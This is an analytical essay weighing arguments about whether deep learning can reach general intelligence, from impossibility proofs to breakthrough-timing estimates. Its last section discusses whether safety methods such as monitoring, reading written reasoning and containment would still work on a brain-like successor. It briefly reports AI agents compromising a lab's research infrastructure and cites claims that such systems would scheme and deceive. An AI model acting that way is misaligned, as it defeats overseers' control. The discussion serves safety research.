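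For example, a program that was right on 53% of a million new pairs would be enough to answer the question, because guessing would almost never score above 50.2%. A fast method for learning human behaviour would therefore also provide a fast way to solve an NP-hard puzzle, so if the puzzle has no fast solution, no such learning method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only in undemanding tests. They also argue that training the parts of a mind separately wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and combine the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

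### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Step 1 is mistaken because the method only has to learn from human behaviour, whereas the box might contain something completely different. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof works only if the method can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. That is much harder than learning to behave like a person, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that it is infeasible in general. For example, a computer can calculate a cryptographic hash function quickly, but nobody can learn to predict the function's output from examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

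Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that networks already do. If the examples were photographs from ImageNet and their labels, every step of the proof would still hold, yet networks have been good at classifying those photographs since 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

The theorem's supporters could answer that the examples aren't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate them efficiently, but hash functions also meet that requirement. Supporters could also say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that the examples could then include the intermediate steps the person wrote down, which might make the algorithm much easier to learn. If the person used a secret key that was missing from the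 examples, no learner could predict the result, but it would be odd to call that failure a lack of intelligence.

Guerzhoy's objection refutes the proof, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he doesn't claim that it does. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure makes it hard to learn. The journal that published the theorem also published his objection, in 2026.

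Even a repaired version of the proof might not rule out general intelligence. NP-hardness describes how quickly the required computation grows as situations become more complex. It doesn't give the amount needed at any particular level of complexity, and developers need to reach the human level only once.

A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either NP-hard problems can be solved quickly or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second possibility is not absurd, because nobody would be around to ask on planets where it didn't happen. The argument is good evidence that some physical process can produce intelligence with finite resources. But evolution had a whole planet and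 hundreds of millions of years, so the argument doesn't show that developers have the resources to repeat it.

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, two of whom also worked on the theorem, compares attempts to recreate the mind with European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain. Europeans had samples to study and tried ingredients such as glass, soapstone and animal bones, but they didn't make true porcelain until 1708, about four centuries after the Chinese. Fifty possible ingredients can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways. Spies helped by sending home details of the method, but people trying to recreate the mind have no existing recipe to steal.

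But the number of possible recipes is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good one. Johann Böttger, the alchemist who succeeded in Saxony, didn't try a quadrillion mixtures. As Guest and colleagues note, a potter whose porcelain is nearly transparent enough may need only a small change to the recipe. Gradient descent also relies on small improvements, and it regularly finds good networks among far more possibilities than the potters had.

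### No free lunch

People sometimes use David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem to argue against the possibility of general intelligence. It shows that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, or even better than guessing.

Mushrooms that are either tall or short and either spotted or plain come in four kinds. Suppose a learner finds out that three kinds are edible and has to guess about the fourth. Two rules fit the evidence, one in which the fourth kind is edible and one in which it is poisonous. If both rules are equally likely, every learner will be right half the time, whether it expects the pattern to continue or to break.

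The theorem applies only if every rule counts equally, and almost all possible rules have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no features instead of two, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to divide mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Fewer than 2^1,001 of those could be written as a computer program of 1,000 bits or fewer. The average is therefore almost entirely over rules for which knowing whether one mushroom is poisonous doesn't help predict whether the next one is.

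Real-world data has regularities. For instance, neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a cat is still a cat if it appears further to the left. Convolutional networks, which look for the same features everywhere in a picture, have assumptions like these built in. Guerzhoy gives them as an example of a learner that suits its problem.

The theorem also applies to brains, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. It does show that every learner needs assumptions, so deep learning's success depends on how well its assumptions fit the world. They fit photographs and text well, but nobody has proved that they fit everything a generally intelligent system would have to learn.

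### Following a ball through a thousand swaps

Some theorems do establish limits on transformers. Suppose five cups are in a row with a ball under the second, and someone keeps swapping pairs of cups.

| Positions swapped | Where the ball is |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 |

A person can follow any number of swaps by updating the ball's position after each one. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this, because it has a fixed number of layers, each building only on the ones below. A model with 100 layers can't use one layer for each of 1,000 swaps.

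In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a simple kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a transformer with realistic limits on numerical precision can compute in one pass. Together with a 1989 result by David Barrington, this means that no such transformer can keep track of five cups through an unlimited number of swaps in one pass, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same. With four cups, a shortcut makes the task possible with a fixed number of layers.

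This limit is less severe than it sounds. A network could combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, and every later pair at the same time. Repeating this would reduce 1,000 swaps to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and to one after ten rounds. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers could therefore follow extremely long sequences if it learned this method in training. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can learn similar shortcuts, although these were often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

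Other tasks don't seem to have such shortcuts. One example is finding the output of a large electronic circuit in which each switch depends on earlier ones. Nobody knows a general way to do this without working through the circuit more or less in order.

A model can avoid the limit by writing down its intermediate steps. In the example, it would write "4, 4, 5, 1". Each number depends only on the one before it and the next swap, so the model can work it out in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that are tractable for an ordinary computer. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested the effect of writing steps on tasks that included combining many rearrangements of five items. Shallow transformers did badly when they had to answer immediately, but very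 well when trained to write the steps first.

This is like the taxi network, which couldn't learn a starting charge until it had a third adjustable number. The proof about one pass is correct, but it doesn't apply to today's leading models as people use them, because they reason at length before they answer. The theorem about written steps shows only that suitable weights exist, so Byrnes, who doubts that notes can replace learning, could accept it and still argue that training won't find them.

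### Small errors over many steps

Writing 1,000 steps gives a model 1,000 chances to make a mistake, and one wrong position can spoil every later one. LeCun has used this to argue that models that produce one token at a time have no future. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
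|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At an error rate of 1%, a model would complete 1,000 steps about 4 times in 100,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster in a few hard places, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did in the Google study of easy questions. Also, most tokens in a long answer are easy to get right or have several acceptable alternatives.

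The more important assumption is that a model can't correct its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps but checks its work and repairs 99% of the errors. Only 0.01% of steps would leave a lasting error, so the model would complete 1,000 steps 90% of the time. If it repaired only 90% of the errors, its success rate would be 37%. The argument is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check. A model can test code to find out whether something is wrong, but the flaws in a business plan may not show for months.

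The best models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a week, according to METR. If such a task required a million tokens, a 50% success rate would mean fewer than one fatal error in every 1.4 million tokens. Either the models make very few fatal errors or they fix most of their mistakes before those become fatal, and LeCun's argument led people to expect neither.

Even so, the formula has some empirical support. In a 2025 essay on the "half-life" of AI agents, Ord found that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task. At a constant risk, a model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. People's success seemed to fall more slowly, perhaps because they recover better from mistakes. But newer models have a much lower risk of failure per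 minute, as their longer time horizons show. LeCun's formula may describe any one model well, but it can't set a limit on future models unless the error rate stops falling.

### A network that exists but that training can't find

Defenders of deep learning, too, misuse a theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that a network with one middle layer can match any continuous function as closely as anyone wants, over a limited range of inputs, if the layer is large enough. Some people conclude that a large enough network can learn anything.

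The theorem is easy to understand for networks like the taxi example, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit in the middle layer can add one bend to a straight line, and enough short straight pieces can follow any curve. Ten equal pieces can follow the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, and 100 pieces to within 0.000025.

But the theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be. Dividing the range of one input into ten pieces produces ten regions, but doing the same for each of 100 inputs produces 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range or specify how many training examples would be needed. A giant table of questions and answers could also match any finite record of human behaviour, but this doesn't show that tables are a promising route to general intelligence.

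Training can fail even when a small network could solve the problem. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights up when an odd number of the switches on a secret list are on. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is lit for each one. A small network with the right weights can predict the lamp perfectly. But a guess at the list that is wrong about just one switch predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about every switch, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer, unlike the potters with their porcelain. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent gets almost no useful information from such a problem, and that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of switches. Ordinary algebra, though, can find the list from little more than 100 examples.

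The universal approximation theorem helps to show what skeptics dispute. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments by whether they imply that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the networks can represent, or not a computation. He finds that a surprising number are about learning. For example, LeCun says that language models lack a world model. A large enough network could presumably represent one, so the objection is about whether training on text would produce it.

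The book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* goes much further and argues that general intelligence is impossible for any computer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the book's argument that building such a system would require modelling things that "mathematics cannot adequately model". It considers the objection that brains are physical systems, that computers can simulate physical systems, and that neural networks can approximate any function. Universal approximation adds little to this objection, for the reasons above. But the book's argument also has a weakness, because developers don't need a mathematical model of a mind before they train a network. For example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture when nobody had a model of how mathematicians think.

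### What a useful theorem would have to show

A proof that deep learning can't reach general intelligence would have to define general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. A small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a system scores 95% on office work and zero on everything else. It passes if office work makes up 95% of the test but fails if it makes up 94%.

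The same paper proves that no program can decide correctly, for every possible system, whether it is generally intelligent. This rules out a universal test for general intelligence, but it doesn't limit what developers can build. A 1953 theorem by Henry Rice shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, almost any property of what programs do, including whether they sort lists correctly. Programmers still write sorting programs, and they can prove that particular ones work.

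The switch problem is a better model for critics' arguments. It has a precisely defined task, a proof that covers gradient descent on any ordinary network, and another method that succeeds. But general intelligence doesn't require finding the list by looking at examples. People can't do that either. They would write down equations and solve them, which a language model can also do. In 2023 Noam Wies and colleagues also proved that networks can learn this kind of rule efficiently if their training examples show the intermediate results.

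Critics would need a similar proof about an ability that people have and general intelligence requires. It would have to cover networks that write notes, use tools and keep learning, and show that they would need an infeasible amount of training even for problems people can solve. Zahavy's example of inventing a new theory might be a candidate, because a half-finished theory may predict no better than the old one, just as a nearly correct list of switches is no better than a random one. But Einstein must have had some clues that he was making progress before he finished general relativity, and a proof would have to show that a trained network couldn't learn to use them.

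## If a different method is needed: delay, usefulness and what carries over

In his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, the doubters' view that general intelligence requires a method nobody has invented yet. He denies that it must therefore be a long way off, as many people conclude. The doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey don't imply a long delay either.

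### How long until the next breakthrough

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. He applies it to the gap between one breakthrough and the next. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, and today is a random moment in the gap, then

chance that the gap lasts at least x more years = t/(t + x).

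For example, there is a one-in-two chance that the gap is at most half over, in which case the remaining wait is at least t, the gap's length so far. The median wait is therefore t. There is a one-in-four chance that the gap is at least three quarters over, in which case the wait is at most t/3.

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander's post, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old.

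| Chance that the next breakthrough has arrived | One as large as the transformer | One as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander stresses the first row's three to five years. Many people who think language models are enough expect general intelligence to take about that long, so needing a new method is no reason to stop worrying about it. But the lower rows follow from the same formula, and a doubter can cite them just as fairly.

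### What the rule leaves out

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with middle layers, in 1967, and models that reason at length, in 2024. If general intelligence needs a change as large as the 2024 one, the rule gives an even chance of it within two years. If it needs a change as large as the 1967 one, the rule gives a 25% chance within about 20 years and an even chance within 59. Anyone who uses the rule must therefore first decide how different the missing method is, and the two sides disagree about that.

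The rule would have done badly at some points in the past. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have implied only a 7% chance that the next landmark on Alexander's list was 40 years away, which it was. In 2009, just before deep learning took off, it would have implied a 2% chance of a breakthrough within a year. These are the worst years to test it on, and it would have done better in between. The rule uses no information about AI, so anyone who knows something about the missing method should be able to improve on it.

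It also treats breakthroughs as interchangeable. The next advance as important as the transformer might make training ten times cheaper without enabling a model to learn on the job. Alexander's figures are for the next large breakthrough, so they apply to general intelligence only if that breakthrough provides whatever current methods lack.

Other skeptics think several things are missing, such as learning from few examples, reliability, coping with new situations and having original ideas, and they expect each to need its own solution. If three separate breakthroughs were needed, each as large as the transformer and independent of the others, the median wait for all three would be about 35 years, and it would take 15 years instead of 3 to reach a 25% chance of success.

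*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, offers some support for this view. It reports a fairly broad consensus that the current method is not enough for human-level AGI, and lists better memory, continual learning and sound decisions in interactive settings among what is missing. But it calls these "evolutions" of the present method, and many researchers with access to the largest models are already working on them. A good way of updating weights during use might solve continual learning and much of the memory problem together, so treating the problems as independent overstates the delay.

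### More researchers, harder problems

Researchers may already have found the easy ideas, leaving harder ones for later. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more people as they grow, which roughly offsets the added difficulty and keeps the time between advances constant. AI has gained researchers exceptionally fast, so he expects the next breakthrough to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

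This would be more convincing if the new researchers were looking for a successor. Most of them work on language models, and Alexander himself says the leading companies won't risk a different method while the present one keeps improving. He thinks that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then carry on from where they had left off.

That has some precedent, since researchers had the main ideas behind deep learning long before 2010 but lacked the data and the fast chips. If the next method is in the same position, researchers could use today's data centres to identify it quickly. But if nobody has had the necessary idea, a few months of trying existing proposals won't help.

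Cheap computing also lets more people search for a different method. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations while growing up. On leading chips of 2022, that many calculations would cost about 420,000 dollars. A start-up can afford this, but no one could have in 1990. However, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of thousands, and people with enough computing power may still not know what to do with it.

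Even after someone finds the right method, developers will need time to make it work well. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander argues that developers spent most of those years scaling up, and that a new method could use the computers they have now. The claim about computers is probably right if the method still relies on multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what AI chips are built for. It would be wrong for some of the possibilities Genewein's group mentions, such as networks that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do, and run on special hardware.

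### Could today's systems find their successor?

Language models can help researchers find a route to general intelligence even if the models never reach it themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

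The agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems. Very little of their output was high-level planning, which is where a search for a new method would have to begin. A person also stepped in to help at least once in over half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

All this work may speed up research much less than it seems to. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 73, so research is 1.37 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would still take 70 days. One guess, in an analysis on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Good companies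 do still check code before accepting it, as a reader objected, but code can pass a check without having been worth writing.

Google seems to have given two different answers about whether AI is speeding up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

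Both statements could be true. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, and AI does half of that work, then AI is a major factor and the pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu also used "self-improvement" broadly, to include helping people find bugs. The setting may matter too, since a company has reasons to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about its progress. The October finding is more useful here because it is about the speed of the whole process. But it doesn't settle the question for other companies, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

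Improving language models is also a different job from replacing them. Agents could help replace them by testing many unpopular ideas that no one has time to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses and discover algorithms better than the best human designs, and identifies checking these ideas as the new bottleneck. Checking a new learning method can take a lot of computing, because a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. But if a method's main advantage is learning from few examples, a small experiment should reveal that advantage.

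Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can learn continually, expects them to be no more than a helpful tool for finding a new method, like a search engine. He once used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how a discovery might be simple in hindsight and still elude everyone for a very long time. Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis, working with Claude. The proof makes the comparison with a search engine hard to defend, though it doesn't show that a model can invent a new kind of learning, because that problem, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, has no precise statement.

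### When does a change count as a new method?

Estimates of the delay also depend on what counts as a new method. Genewein and colleagues use "paradigm shifts" only for dramatic changes, such as completely new network designs or training procedures, and consider them nearly impossible to predict. But they list explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, and discuss adding robust internal world models as an evolution of existing methods. If a future language model contained a world model, LeCun could say developers had abandoned the language-model approach, while the developers could say they had improved it.

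The same thing has already happened with systems that combine a neural network with search, computer code or a proof checker. Marcus calls them hybrids and counts their success as evidence for his view that networks need symbolic methods, while others call them deep learning with tools.

If a generally intelligent system appeared in 2030 and was a large trained network that writes and runs its own programs, Marcus could say that it needed the programs, and his opponents could say that a network learned to write them. If no such system appeared, Marcus could blame too little use of symbolic methods, and his opponents could blame too little computing power. Both sides could explain either outcome without admitting a mistake, so neither would have made a real prediction.

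They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who has to build the symbolic part and how much the system must depend on it.

| System | Symbolic part | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | A search through possible moves | Programmers, who designed it into the system |
| A model that proves theorems in Lean | A program that checks each step | People, who built it for mathematicians |
| A language model that runs code | A programming language and the program itself | People created the language, and the model writes the program |
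| GPT-6 Astra in the ARC games | Short symbolic descriptions of each game | Apparently the model |

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest hybrid. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the usual formula for such ratings, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full version. Marcus can fairly count this as a success for combining the two kinds of method.

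A model's use of code is weaker evidence for Marcus. People invented programming languages for their own use, and nobody concludes that a scientist who relies on one lacks general intelligence. A fairer comparison would give a person and a model the same tools. If the model still failed where the person succeeded, and adding a hand-built reasoning component fixed the failure, Marcus would have a strong case. His opponents would have a strong case if more training fixed it instead.

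Under Goertzel's test, a system counts as a language-model system if the language model supplies most of its intelligence and coordinates its other parts. Most coding agents meet both conditions. If one of them became generally intelligent, it would refute both the claim about language models and the claim about the whole approach, however many symbolic tools it used. Marcus's own view could still be right, because he never claimed that a generally intelligent system would have no neural networks.

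### Value without generality

Present methods could transform the economy even if they never led to general intelligence. Genewein's group estimates that better hardware and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and under 1,000 dollars in ten. The group calls the result "cognitive industrialization" and compares it to the spread of machinery in the Industrial Revolution.

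This forecast doesn't require AI to gain new abilities. In one of the group's examples, AI converted a program called Bun, with half a million lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Few companies can afford many such projects now, but in ten years a small business might order one as casually as it orders printing.

The fall in costs might not last ten years, and computing is only part of the cost. Suppose a report needs 100 dollars' worth of computing and 100 dollars' worth of an expert's time to check it. After two years at the same rate of decline, the computing costs 6.25 dollars, but the total has fallen only from 200 dollars to about 106. The less people can trust a system, the more they have to spend on supervising it and the less they save. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase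 the pressure to automate them.

A narrow system can avoid some of this cost by being very reliable at one job, as Waymo's taxis show, but the engineering takes years and has to start again for the next job. This is the main economic difference between a useful system and a general one. If a generally intelligent system could learn a new job about as quickly as a person, it would also be worth using for the millions of tasks too small to justify paying a team of engineers.

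Success with narrow systems could speed the search for a successor by bringing in money for research into other methods, or slow it by giving companies a reason to keep improving what already sells. Brooks's comparison with five-year-olds who all chase the ball suggests that success will slow the search. But investors have also funded LeCun's and Silver's companies, which are pursuing rival ideas.

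### Would today's safety methods still work?

Researchers have spent years learning to align language models, which means making them do what people intend. If a different method produces general intelligence, some of that work may be useless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, raised this concern in a 2023 podcast. He didn't expect the methods of the time to produce general intelligence, but he thought the money going into AI might lead somebody to stumble on a method that did. Techniques designed for language models would then offer little protection.

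Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 5%, replied that new methods usually work with existing safety techniques. Training on human feedback, for example, requires a system that learns from rewards, but depends little on the network's design. Someone could replace the transformer with another architecture, or gradient descent with a learned training procedure, and still use human feedback. Pope accepted that the technique might need adjusting, but regarded this as ordinary engineering.

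The record since then mostly supports Pope on this point. Long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning changed language models greatly, and developers still train them on human feedback. But those changes kept the transformer and gradient descent, so they are weak evidence about a successor that uses neither. Even if a technique can still be applied, it may not work. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

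Byrnes has more specific reasons to worry about a successor. He expects general intelligence to come from a method that resembles the human brain's learning algorithm. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would work things out for itself, more as AlphaZero did. He thinks this would make it much more prone to scheming and deception. He also expects it to need a thousand times less computing power to train than the language models of 2022, and to keep learning while in use.

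These features would affect some safety methods more than others.

| Safety method | What it relies on | Would it work on a brain-like system? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | A system that learns from rewards | Developers could apply it, with uncertain results |
| Reading the system's written reasoning | Reasoning in ordinary language | Only if the system also reasoned in words |
| Testing before release | Abilities that stay much the same afterwards | Poorly, because the system could learn new ones |
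| Monitoring large data centres | Training that needs enormous computing power | Not if training is cheap |
| Isolation and access controls | People's control of the computers | Mostly, though a more capable system is harder to contain |

Rules aimed at one kind of AI could also push research towards another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on those models fell by 59%, but growth in work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. All of those models used the same basic method, so this is only indirect evidence. Byrnes worries about something similar on a larger scale. He says researchers who want to replace language models already present their work as safer, so campaigns targeting language models could help them.

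Much of his argument depends on human intelligence having a fairly simple method behind it. His evidence is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a roughly uniform structure, and that the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. Critics answer that brains are extremely messy, and that decades of neuroscience have not found a simple algorithm in them. Pope also thinks that the brain and present networks learn in broadly similar ways, by applying a simple learning process to complicated data. If so, even a brain-like successor might be similar enough to present networks for current safety methods to be a good starting point.

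Researchers could test this on a small scale by using each promising new learning method to train a small system and checking whether human feedback changes its behaviour as reliably as it does a language model's. Byrnes doubts that such tests would give much warning, because he thinks a brain-like method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less. He therefore wants researchers to prepare now by studying how the brain produces human motives such as kindness. If he is right about the successor, the human brain is a working example they can already study, whereas the imagined Gunpowder Safety Committee of 1400 had no uranium to study.
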